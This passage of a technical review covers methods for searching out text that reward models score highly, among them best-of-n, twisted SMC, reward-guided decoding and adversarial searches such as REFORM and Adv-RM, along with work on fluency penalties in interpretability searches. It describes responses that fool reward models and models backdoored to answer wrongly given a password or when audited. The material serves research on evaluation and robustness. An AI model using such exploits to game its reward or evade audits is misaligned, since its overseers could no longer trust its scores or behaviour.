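Much of QAlign's lead over best-of-n probably comes from voting, because a vote that ignores the reward model beats best-of-n by 8.8 points. The weighted vote is a fairer comparison because it targets the same distribution as QAlign. However, it uses independent samples, so it works poorly when the language model rarely produces high-scoring responses. QAlign beats it by 7.9 points overall. More than half of that lead comes from IFEval, a test of following instructions, and the lead on the other four benchmarks averages 3.3 points.

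### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo: dropping poor openings early

QAlign generates a full ending before checking whether a change helped. The method in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) instead builds many responses in parallel and drops the unpromising ones before they are complete. The target distribution is p(y) · φ(y), scaled to sum to 1, where φ is any positive score for a complete response. Setting φ(y) = exp(r(y) / β) gives the KL optimum again.

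A reward model scores complete responses, so the method needs an estimate of how good each incomplete one is likely to become. Zhao and colleagues call this estimate a twist function, ψ, and train a network to compute it. In the simplest version, the steps are:

1. Start K empty responses and let the language model add one token to each.
2. Weight each partial response by ψ(with the new token) / ψ(without it), which is high if the new token improved the response's prospects.
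3. Draw K partial responses from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. This copies strong ones and drops weak ones.
4. Repeat until the responses are complete. In the last step, use the real score φ in place of the estimate.

If four partial responses have weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, the last one has 80% of the total weight and fills 3.2 of the four places on average. Its copies all share the same opening, so the final set may contain little variety.

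The best twist for a partial response is the average of φ over all the endings that the language model might write. Suppose opening A leads to a response worth either 6 or −6 points with equal probability, and opening B always leads to one worth 4. At β = 1, the best twist is (e^6 + e^−6) / 2 ≈ 202 for A and e^4 ≈ 55 for B, so the method favours A. At β = 6, the values are about 1.54 and 1.95, so it favours B. With a small β, the search can favour an opening that might lead to an excellent ending even if it is just as likely to lead to a poor one.

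Since the final step uses the true score, a poorly trained twist wastes samples but doesn't change the target. Zhao and colleagues can also use the twist to choose tokens, which finds good responses with a smaller K. The weights then include the ratio of each token's probability under the reference model to its probability under the search. The same correction would apply to a search that sampled at a low temperature, so temperature would not add a prior here, although it does in QAlign. Truncation would still add one, because no weight can restore a token that the search never draws.

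### Reward-guided decoding: choosing one token at a time

A cheaper approach writes a single response and consults a reward model at every token. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, give the general form. Each possible next token receives the score

log p(token | text so far) + w · V(text so far, with the token),

where V estimates the value of the partial response and w sets the weight of the reward. A large w corresponds to a small β. The search usually considers only the k most probable tokens and either takes the one with the best score or samples among them.

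Sampling from these scores over the full vocabulary produces exactly the KL optimum if w · V equals the logarithm of the optimal twist. With any other V, or if the search always takes the highest-scoring token, the formula doesn't correspond to a simple distribution over whole responses.

Some methods use an ordinary reward model as V, although it was trained to score only complete responses. Rashid and colleagues cite earlier work finding that such models can give arbitrary scores to partial text. Other methods train V to predict the average final reward when the language model writes the rest. In the example above, from Rashid and colleagues, this average is 0 for opening A and 4 for opening B. The search would therefore choose B and could no longer reach the 6-point response.

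Rashid and colleagues argue that V shouldn't depend on the language model. They train V to predict the reward of the best possible ending, which favours A. This suits a search for the highest reward, but it weakens the constraint on naturalness. V would give an opening the same value even if only one ending in a billion earned the 6 points, and the search would then have to write that improbable ending one token at a time. The KL optimum does depend on how probable the good endings are, so a method that aims for it has to take the language model into account.

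Token-by-token search can move much further from ordinary text than best-of-n for the same number of reward scores. Scoring ten candidate tokens at each of 200 positions takes 2,000 scores. Best-of-2,000 uses the same number, but it can return only a response sampled from the language model alone. The token search could choose a token with a probability of 0.01 at every position, even if it considers only the model's ten most likely tokens, and the resulting text would have a cross-entropy of 4.6 nats per token. The log-probability term has to prevent this, so the balance between w and the truncation matters as much here as λ does for a perplexity penalty.

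### Finding readable responses that a reward model misjudges

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a test of reward models that uses this kind of decoding to find readable responses that are clearly good or clearly bad but receive the wrong score. The reward model fails if it scores a bad response above the good response in the original training pair, or a good response below the bad one.

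To find bad responses with high scores, they first train a language model on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each step, the search takes that model's k most probable tokens and chooses the one with the highest value of

r(partial response) + α · log p(token).

The first term raises the score, and the second keeps the text fluent. To find good responses with low scores, the search uses a model trained on the correct labels and minimizes the reward. The 2025 formula for this case adds the fluency term instead of subtracting it, which would favour improbable tokens. A later version, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang), corrects the sign.

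Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM's search on two sets of preference data about helpfulness and safety, with 42,537 and 75,077 training pairs, and 512 test examples from each. The reward models and the language models both started from Mistral 7B. The researchers used Google's Gemini to check whether each response was still clearly good or bad, and GPT-2's perplexity to measure readability. They compared the search with random changes to the text and with prompts asking a large language model to vary particular attributes. REFORM found misjudged good responses more effectively than either alternative, and misjudged bad responses about as effectively.

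These results show that a reward model can make serious errors on fluent text, not only on gibberish. With Qwen 2.5 14B, the search produced responses that exploited a weakness in handling several languages, which Pathmanathan and Huang did not see with Mistral. But a search can find only failures that its language model is likely to write, and a model trained to write bad answers is an unusual prior. Developers who search with an ordinary chat model might rarely see the same responses.

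A small amount of new data helped, as it did in the adversarial training by Bukharin and colleagues. Pathmanathan and Huang took the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model had the lowest loss, generated failures for them, added the corrected pairs to the training data and retrained from scratch. They tested the new reward model on responses with added padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. The later version of the paper reports that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered pairs. Best-of-16 responses chosen by the new reward model were about as readable as those chosen by the original, and slightly less harmful.

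### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal KL

Sampling keeps text close to a language model's usual output, but the text can still get worse as the search pushes the reward higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then searched for responses that a proxy scored highly and checked them with the gold model.

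The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fit the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a / b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they tested it with n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

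At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning changed the gold score less than best-of-n did, both while the score was rising and later while it was falling. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds to the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. Best-of-n makes no such changes, except where an unrelated feature happens to occur together with a rewarded one. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. The same KL divergence can therefore reflect quite different amounts of optimization, so a limit of 10 nats doesn't keep text equally natural under every method.

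Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of an explicit KL penalty during reinforcement learning. At a given KL divergence, the penalty led to higher proxy scores but no measurable gain in gold scores. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping training early. The higher proxy score benefits a researcher who only wants high-scoring text near the reference model, but for a developer who wants better responses, it means the penalty widened the gap between apparent and real quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm also limited how much the policy could change at each step, even with the explicit penalty set to zero.

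### What later work has changed

Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n with a formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper bound. Where the formula overestimates the divergence, best-of-n used even less than the comparison assumed, which strengthens the finding that reinforcement learning uses more.

The rise and fall also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, and uses GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. The formula for reinforcement learning fit the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

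Faria and Smith found the same pattern in actual accuracy. On school mathematics problems, best-of-n with a specialized reward model improved at first and briefly beat QAlign, but its error rate began to rise before 4,096 samples per problem. With the general-purpose Tülu 3 reward model, the error rate began to rise after fewer samples. QAlign's accuracy kept improving in both cases. It chooses an answer by a vote among samples from a fixed distribution, so extra computing doesn't make it favour ever more extreme rewards.

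Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If training uses M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from the reference model, they prove that the average true reward can rise by at most

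σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2sM))),

where s is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. At K = 5.91, the limit from K is 3.44σ. This is only a little above the 3.24σ that a perfect judge would gain, on average, by picking the best of 1,000 responses. The limit from the data rises very slowly. Even with s = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

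Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from a chat model at temperature 1. They then selected among the responses with the proxy and recorded the highest average gold score over all values of n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Reweighting the same responses by their exponentiated rewards, as a KL penalty would, gave almost the same fit.

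A curve in log M did nearly as well, at 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for a square root. The researchers also needed the gold model to locate each peak, which a developer with only the proxy can't do. For a search by sampling, n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons under this rule, because K grows like log n. The rule doesn't extend to searches that swap or remap tokens, since a chat model wrote every response in the experiment.

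## Does fluent text make the target easier to interpret?

Researchers argue that a fluency constraint keeps the search from getting stuck on poor texts, and that people learn more from text they can read. Most of the evidence comes from searches for text that activates features inside language models. That evidence gives little support to either argument for a fluency penalty, but it doesn't rule out that other ways of using a language model in the search could help.

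### Does a fluency penalty help the search?

Thompson and colleagues think a fluency penalty can help the search. They credit EPO's range of penalty strengths, along with its restarts, with helping it escape local optima, but they left comparisons with other methods to future work. This is plausible because gibberish may contain many narrow peaks where a search gets stuck, and a preference for fluency could help it avoid them. But a penalty could also create new local optima, because each swap then has to keep the text probable as well as raise the activation.

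Cardoso and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Their targets were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into thousands of features, each ideally responding to one concept. They chose 50 features from the last three layers, favouring those on which an unpenalized token-swap search had done badly, which left a penalty plenty of room to improve the results. Even so, activations fell as the constant λ rose from 0.3 to 9.

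This is good evidence against a constant penalty, but EPO uses several strengths at once. Two direct comparisons of EPO with unpenalized search conflict, and neither isolates the effect of the penalty. EPO usually did worse in Cardoso and colleagues' experiments, but Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found in *ContextBench* that it reached the higher activation on 92.4% of features from the same model. They gave EPO a population of eight texts and the unpenalized search only one (Cardoso and colleagues gave it six). They also counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which excluded more than half of the unpenalized search's texts. When both searches targeted a feature's average activation over the text instead of its peak, the unpenalized search did better on 68.4% of features, even with the same filter.

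A language model seems to help more when it suggests changes to the text. Graham and colleagues added this to EPO in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o reads the current texts every 50 rounds and writes new candidates based on them. The second, called inpainting, uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the words on both sides. Every 15 rounds, the search freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, freezes each remaining token with 25% probability, and has LLaDA rewrite the rest. In a 36-token text, about 20 tokens change at once.

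Inpainting did better than standard EPO on 60% of features and worse on 37%. The GPT-4o version did better on 57% and worse on 38%. The gains are modest, and part of them may come from changing many tokens together, which lets a search move on from a text that no single-token swap can improve.

Starting from fluent text may help too. Cardoso and colleagues found that searches starting from text written by a language model did better than searches starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. But they used only one starting text of each kind, chosen because one had done best and the other worst in an earlier run. The difference may be due more to those two texts than to fluency.

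### Do people understand penalized text better?

When Thompson and colleagues wrote that larger fluency judges lead to more understandable texts, they were giving their own impression. They collected no ratings.

Cardoso and colleagues had three people, one of them an author of the paper, rate texts for 60 features: the 50 described above and 10 more for which the search had exceeded the highest activation in a dataset of ordinary text. For each feature, the raters saw three texts in random order, one each from the unpenalized search, the same search with λ = 1, and ADAPT, the researchers' own method. They rated each text from 1, for no discernible pattern, to 5, for an obvious pattern that matched the feature. A 3 meant the pattern made sense in context but was not evident from the text alone. The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement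 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The penalty did not significantly change the ratings. It seemed to make very high and very low ratings slightly less common, without raising the average much.

Activation mattered more than fluency. Among texts from the unpenalized search, those with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (r = 0.645), and those with higher activations than every dataset example were overwhelmingly interpretable. The correlation may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers added 10 features for their high activations, and extreme cases tend to strengthen a correlation.

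One neuron studied by Thompson and colleagues suggests why gibberish can be interpretable. The neuron responds to phrases that introduce examples. The text they found that activates it most strongly, at 10.16, is `following column: Thedate*KKril%). example,`, which has a cross-entropy of 8.16, far outside the normal range. A much more fluent text, `Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example`, has a cross-entropy of 3.48 and activates the neuron less strongly, at 7.34. A reader can find the word "example" in both texts.

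There are two reasons to be cautious about the null result. First, λ = 1 may have been too weak. Most of the rated features came from later layers, where activations tend to be larger. If a feature's activation can reach 100, a swap that raises it by 6 improves the objective at λ = 1 even if it also raises the cross-entropy by 5 nats per token. The penalized texts may therefore have been little more fluent than the others. Cardoso and colleagues did not collect ratings for the stronger penalties.

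The second is that the raters already knew what pattern each feature responded to, because they saw the researchers' explanation of it and the dataset examples that activated it most. They only had to recognize that pattern, and one telltale word in a line of gibberish is enough for that. Fluency might help more when someone has to discover the pattern from the text alone.

### Why ADAPT's better ratings don't settle the question

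ADAPT's texts received significantly higher ratings than those from either version of the token-swap search. It does use a fluency penalty, which rises gradually to a maximum of λ = 3. But it differs from the other searches in several other ways:

- It builds its starting texts from tokens that the language model considers likely, instead of starting from a given or random text.
- In about half of its rounds, it draws new tokens from the language model's predictions instead of using gradients.
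- It maintains three separate groups of texts, so that variations on one text can't take over the whole search.

ADAPT also reached higher activations than the unpenalized search on 70.4% of the 486 features in the main experiment. Since higher activation went with better ratings, a better search could explain the improvement even if the penalty contributed nothing. The first two differences are another confound, because they favour probable text even when λ is zero. To measure the penalty's contribution, researchers would need to rate texts from ADAPT with the penalty switched off, which this study did not do.

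### Fluency ratings and known answers in ContextBench

The human ratings in *ContextBench* measure fluency, not interpretability. Five people rated how natural 80 short texts sounded on a scale from 0 to 5, and their average ratings closely followed cross-entropy (ρ = 0.94). The texts were single sentences that ranged from near-gibberish to GPT-4o's prose, so cross-entropy could easily separate them. Macocco and colleagues found perplexity to be an unreliable measure of fluency because of repetition and differences in length, which matter less in single sentences.

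Two other experiments by Graham and colleagues are more informative about interpretation. In one, the search rewrites a sentence in a short story so that a language model predicts a different word later on. A search can succeed through an uninteresting shortcut, such as putting the target word itself into the sentence. Among 20 stories that the researchers checked by hand, EPO and the unpenalized search each took such a shortcut in eight. The version in which GPT-4o rewrites the candidates did so in two, although GPT-4o did not know the target word.

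The other experiment had a known correct answer. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password, then searched for text that made wrong answers more likely. If fluency helps a search reveal what the model responds to, EPO should find the password more often than the unpenalized search. It recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases, compared with 2.5% without the penalty, a difference of about one text out of the 50 per method. Neither method recovered a password of two or three tokens.

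Changing the target helped far more. Another model gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. When EPO searched for text that caused wrong answers, its results never resembled the real triggers. The researchers then used examples of the trigger to train a simple detector on the model's internal state, and searched for text that activated the detector. These texts were much closer to the real triggers and caused wrong answers nearly every time. But the method requires examples of the trigger, so it would not help someone who had no idea what to look for.

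Graham and colleagues also describe a feature whose published description was misleading. Texts that GPT-4o wrote from the description activated the feature only weakly, while the EPO-based searches showed that the feature responds mostly to the number "1". The searches improved understanding of the feature, but they did so by using the model's gradients and activations, which GPT-4o did not have. A search without a fluency penalty might have found the same thing.

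### What a fluency penalty can remove

An older experiment shows how a penalty can make text more readable but less accurate. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took ordinary prompts and searched for different prompts that would lead a language model to give the same responses. For each of 100 prompts, they generated 100 responses d₁, …, d₁₀₀ with Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, and looked for the prompt z that minimized

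−(1/100) · Σ log p(dᵢ | z) − γ · log p(z).

The first term is small when the new prompt makes the original responses likely. The second term is the fluency penalty, and γ sets its strength. The published formula has the opposite sign on this term, which would favour improbable prompts. The researchers measured success by the KL divergence between the responses to the original prompt and those to the new one.

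With the penalty set to γ = 0.05, the prompts contained fewer strange tokens and were somewhat more fluent, but they matched the originals less well. The unpenalized search found the closer match for 70% of the prompts. Restricting the search to tokens that occur in an English corpus also removed the special characters, and it did not measurably worsen the match. This restriction excluded about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

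However, a prompt that matches the original more closely can be harder to interpret. GPT-4 read the responses to "Describe the star formation process" and guessed that the prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?" Its guess had a divergence of 16.3, while an optimized string of mostly broken words had a divergence of 4.4, a closer match. GPT-4's guess is still more useful to anyone who wants to know what the original prompt asked.

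When Melamed and colleagues replaced individual tokens with a placeholder for unknown text, the responses generally changed more for optimized prompts than for ordinary ones, so the strange tokens did affect the responses. On the "dog" frontier, by contrast, most of the gibberish added very little. A researcher therefore can't tell by looking whether an odd token matters, but replacing it and scoring the text again is a test that takes little compute.

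A fluency penalty can also hide what a network responds to. The "example" neuron reacts strongly to misspellings such as "exmaple" and "For exampl,", which a strong penalty would tend to exclude. Below an activation of about 5, it also responds to many unrelated texts. Across 60 runs of EPO, the highest activation among texts with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6. In the runs where this maximum was low, the fluent texts could have been clear but unrelated to examples.

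### What changes when the target is a reward model

These results don't apply directly to reward models. A feature has a separate activation at every token, and the searches above mostly targeted the peak or last activation in texts of 10 to 36 tokens, so a reader can often point to the word responsible. A reward model gives one score to a whole response, and the effect of a passage can depend on the rest of the text. The strings that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found scored well only at full length, and a readable phrase in a maximal-reward text may likewise contribute little on its own.

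This also rules out some of the methods. Inpainting needs a score for each token to decide which tokens to freeze, and Graham and colleagues left it out of the story experiment because no such scores were available. A reward model doesn't provide them either. A search could estimate them by removing one token at a time and rescoring the response, but this would be slow for a long response and would miss effects that depend on several tokens together.

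The link between high scores and interpretability may not hold for reward models. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find features that each respond to one pattern, so a very high activation usually means the pattern is in the text. A reward is supposed to combine many qualities. The highest-scoring strings that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found were unreadable. A fluency constraint could therefore be more useful for reward models than it was for features.

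No published study seems to have tested whether fluent maximal-reward text helps people understand a reward model. The closest is the human evaluation by Bukharin and colleagues, in which people judged pairs of responses to check whether a reward model had ranked them wrongly. It didn't test whether people could have predicted the reward model's mistakes. A more direct test would show one group maximal-reward texts from a penalized search and another group texts from an unpenalized one, then ask both to predict which of two new responses the reward model scores higher. Unlike the raters in Cardoso and colleagues' study, these participants wouldn't need an explanation of the target in advance.

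## Does one reward model seem to want different things under different constraints?

The text that a reward model scores highest depends on which texts the search considers, and two searches of the same model can suggest quite different values. The best published example is the study by Christian and colleagues, who searched ten reward models over single tokens and over a list of named concepts, and searched one of the ten over longer strings as well. They didn't set out to compare constraints, and they reworded the question between some of the searches, so part of the difference may come from the prompt.

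### Every one-token answer

The first search used no fluency constraint. Christian and colleagues scored every token in each reward model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies include fragments of code, emoji, whitespace and pieces of words in many languages, but the highest-scoring tokens are mostly readable. The table shows some of the highest scores from two reward models by the same developer, leaving out variants that differ only in capitals or a leading space.

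| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Score | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.562 | freedom | 3.359 |
| felicity | 4.469 | LOVE | 3.250 |
| sonder | 4.219 | LIFE | 3.203 |
| Wonder | 4.188 | CONNECTION | 2.969 |
| HOPE | 4.156 | imagination | 2.844 |
| bliss | 3.922 | Opportunity | 2.641 |

The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The word also scores well as an answer to a question about the worst thing ever, as do "depends" and "impossible", so its high score may have little to do with the question.

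The top scores are unlikely to result just from checking so many tokens. For GRM-Gemma2-2B, "LOVE" scores about seven standard deviations above the average token. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 256,000 would be only about 4.5 standard deviations above the average.

The one-token limit is itself a strong constraint, because the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found needed close to 2,048 tokens to outscore good answers. But the top twenty tokens for GRM-Llama3-8B still include some that aren't sensible answers, such as an end-of-text marker and the programming terms `.Nullable` and `InterruptedException`.

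The vocabulary also affects which tokens rank highest. When Christian and colleagues restricted the rankings to tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share, "felicity" and "sonder" dropped out of GRM-Gemma2-2B's list, and the programming terms dropped out of GRM-Llama3-8B's. The reward models, prompt and scores were the same as in the unrestricted rankings, so the restriction alone accounts for the change.

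### What a perplexity penalty would have selected

Christian and colleagues also list the tokens that are most probable under Google's Gemma models after the same question. These lists show roughly which tokens a perplexity penalty would have favored.

The chat version of Gemma 2 2B ranks "Love" as most probable, with "love" further down its top twenty and "LOVE" just below that. GRM-Gemma2-2B scores the three in the opposite order: 4.281 for "Love", 4.344 for "love" and 4.562 for "LOVE". "Felicity" scores lower than "LOVE" and is also less probable, since it isn't in the chat model's top twenty, so no value of λ could make it win. "Sonder" and all the remaining tokens score lower than "Love" and are less probable. A penalized search would therefore return some form of "love" at any λ, with only the capitalization changing.

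A different reference model would give a different result. Before chat training, Gemma 2 2B ranks "The" as the most likely first token and has no form of "love" in its top twenty, so a search with a strong penalty would select "The". This is partly because the ranking covers only the first token, and "The" usually begins a longer answer. Including the probability that the answer ends there would remove much of its advantage. The larger Gemma 2 27B, also before chat training, has "Pizza" and "God" in its top twenty, so a search that sampled from it would often score those answers with the reward model.

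### A list of concepts that people named

For the second search, Christian and colleagues used about 7,500 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two people or concepts from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. This limits the search to a finite list of human-made names, averaging about two words each, and no language model defines what counts as natural.

Five of the ten reward models put "Unconditional love" first. The table compares the two searches for four of the others.

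| Reward model | Highest-scoring token | Highest-scoring concept |
|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | LOVE | Compassion |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | LOVE | Imagination |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | LOVE | Sports bra |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | LOVE | Gödel, Escher, Bach |

The first search suggests that these four reward models reward the same thing, while the second suggests that they have little in common. "Sports bra" could not have won the first search because it is more than one token. But "Unconditional love" was on the list too, and GRM-Llama3-8B scored it below "Sports bra". Both phrases are ordinary English, so unreadable text doesn't explain the odd result.

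Comparing only the top-scoring item among thousands can exaggerate such differences. Across the whole list, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two reward models was 0.55, so they ordered about 78% of pairs of items the same way, ignoring ties. The average correlation with the human ranking was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs.

Comparing the list with the human ranking shows which items a reward model scores too low, which a free search for the highest-scoring text cannot do. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the reward models was 320. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th for people and 5,913th for the reward models, and "Black people" ranked about 203rd and 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful content lowers the scores of identity terms that often appear in rejected responses. However, the human ranking comes from the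 website's visitors, who are not a representative sample and saw pictures alongside the names.

The prompt also changed, to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" Replacing "greatest" with "best" in the one-token search left the scores highly correlated with the original ones for every reward model, but the change for the concept list was larger because it also dropped the request for one word. Christian and colleagues repeated the list analysis with the original prompt to test how well it generalized, and they have released their output data. Checking whether "Sports bra" still comes first under the original prompt would separate the effect of the list from that of the wording.

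### Longer answers from a token-swap search

The third search allows a cleaner comparison. Christian and colleagues ran a token-swap search for two- and three-token answers on GRM-Gemma2-2B, using the same "greatest thing" prompt. It found "** LIFE." with a score of 9.445 and "** LOVE **" with 9.047. Chatbots use the asterisks to mark bold text.

This reward model gives "LIFE" alone a score of at most 3.859. Adding the asterisks and the full stop therefore raised the score by at least 5.6 points, which corresponds to odds of about 270 to 1 under the Bradley–Terry model. The one-token search suggests that this reward model scores affectionate words highly, while the three-token search suggests that formatting matters more than the choice between "LOVE" and "LIFE". The two results are consistent, because "LOVE" is still the best one-token answer. With a fixed prompt, adding more texts to a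 search either keeps the same winner or finds one that scores higher, so the winner of one set is not necessarily the reward model's general preference.

A fluency constraint might not remove the asterisks in "** LIFE.", because a double asterisk is the second most probable first token in answers from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues asked "What is the best thing ever?" and varied the starting text. A search that began with a row of x's produced a string containing "authentic Love" and ending "Cheers friend!", which scored 9.680. Another began with a sentence claiming that there is no objectively best thing, and produced a string that still contained "no universal best thing ever" and ended with "ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss", scoring 9.336. The first string reads as a recommendation of love and the second as a claim that the question is subjective.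 The gap of 0.34 points corresponds to a predicted 59% preference for the first, so the starting text influenced the apparent message more than the scores would justify.

Many of the long results are ungrammatical, and Christian and colleagues note how many contain emoji. One high-scoring answer to a question about the worst thing ever began "PHD HERE Never measurable" and ended with a claim to be a winner. The first search could have returned an emoji, but not an ungrammatical sentence or self-praise.

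The lowest-scoring text also changed with the number of tokens allowed. Among single tokens, GRM-Gemma2-2B gave its lowest scores, around −9.6, to slurs and words for violence, while GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues suggest that GRM-Gemma2-2B's pattern reflects training for harmlessness and GRM-Llama3.2-3B's reflects training for helpfulness. But in the three-token search with the same prompt, GRM-Gemma2-2B also gave its lowest score, −12.586, to a string of code. The contrast between the two reward models may therefore depend partly on the one-token limit.

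### Frequent words score higher

Christian and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour common words. They checked whether a word's frequency in a large collection of written and spoken English predicted its score as a one-word answer. Positive words tend to be more common in English, so they repeated the analysis controlling for each word's emotional tone. The table shows how many of the ten reward models scored frequent words significantly higher.

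| Question | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

For the two positive questions, emotional tone seems to explain much of why frequent words score higher, since positive words tend to be common. The "worst" question is stronger evidence of a preference for frequent words, because good answers to it are negative and frequent words still score higher. Christian and colleagues compare this preference to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them often, though they suspect it comes from the underlying language model.

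The preference for common words is an average tendency, so a rare word can still score highest. "Felicity" and "sonder" are rare, and "LOVE" in capitals is presumably less common than "love". Fluency constraints also favour common text, so when a constrained search returns ordinary wording, we can't tell from the wording how much of the preference came from the reward model. Christian and colleagues leave open how the frequency effect interacts with KL regularization during training.

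### Responses that a second reward model scores low

For Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the highest-scoring token was "LOVE" and the highest-scoring concept was "Imagination". But when Bukharin and colleagues studied the same model with a very different search called Adv-RM, they found that it could give high scores to responses that simply repeat the prompt.

Adv-RM trains a policy with reinforcement learning, using two reward models, r₁ for the target and r₂ for comparison. For each response y, the training reward is

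- r₁(y) − w · r₂(y), if r₁(y) is above a threshold T
- r₁(y) − C, otherwise.

T is the average score the target gives the starting policy's responses to that prompt. The constant C is meant to make falling below the threshold always worse than passing it. Bukharin and colleagues scaled both reward models' scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried values of w from 8 to 12.

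With w = 10, a response that scores 0.5 on the target and −3 on the comparison model gets 30.5, while one that scores 4 on the target and 0 on the comparison model gets 4. The search would choose the first, although the target scores the second much higher. Adv-RM therefore looks for text that the comparison model scores as low as possible, provided the target scores it above average, rather than for maximal-reward text.

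The formula needs both its unequal weights on the two reward models and its threshold. In a synthetic test, giving the models equal weights cut the success rate under a strict criterion from 92.9% to 16.4%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

The objective has no fluency term and no KL penalty. The responses are mostly readable because the policy starts as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and nothing pushes it to stop writing in normal language. The comparison model also constrains the search, which can find only flaws on which the two reward models disagree.

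Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that did well on RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial response higher than an alternative that a judge considered better. Four people judged 50 examples for each method, and two language models judged examples from 128 prompts.

| Target reward model | Typical flaw | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
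|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeats the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The 24% is unusually low. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may also fool language-model judges. Llama 3 405B is from the same model family as that target, so the two may share a weakness, but a single figure is weak evidence for this.

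By contrast, when Bukharin and colleagues overtrained policies in the ordinary way against the same three targets, human judges counted only 18% to 24% of the responses as successful attacks. Each search, taken alone, supports a different conclusion about the Skywork reward model, and each conclusion is right about the responses that search produced. The ordinarily trained policies suggest that the reward model mostly leads to acceptable answers, while Adv-RM suggests that it rewards copying the question.

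### What retraining changed

Bukharin and colleagues stopped their attack by retraining their own reward models, which were built on Llama 3.1 8B, so it isn't known whether the same retraining would stop the Skywork model from rewarding repeated prompts. Retraining changed RewardBench scores only slightly in every category. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 97.2% to 96.1%, and accuracy on difficult chat rose from 61.2% to 64.0%.

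Ordinary RLHF was also more stable with the retrained reward models. Policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps, although in the synthetic test their best quality was only slightly higher. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The procedure took about three times as much computing as standard RLHF.

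An ordinary chat model wrote the preferred response in every added pair, so retraining teaches the reward model to score typical chatbot text above unusual text. A fluency constraint has a similar effect on the search without changing the reward model. An unconstrained search might then return more natural text, but part of that naturalness would come from the chat model.

### Which conclusions hold for readable and unreadable text

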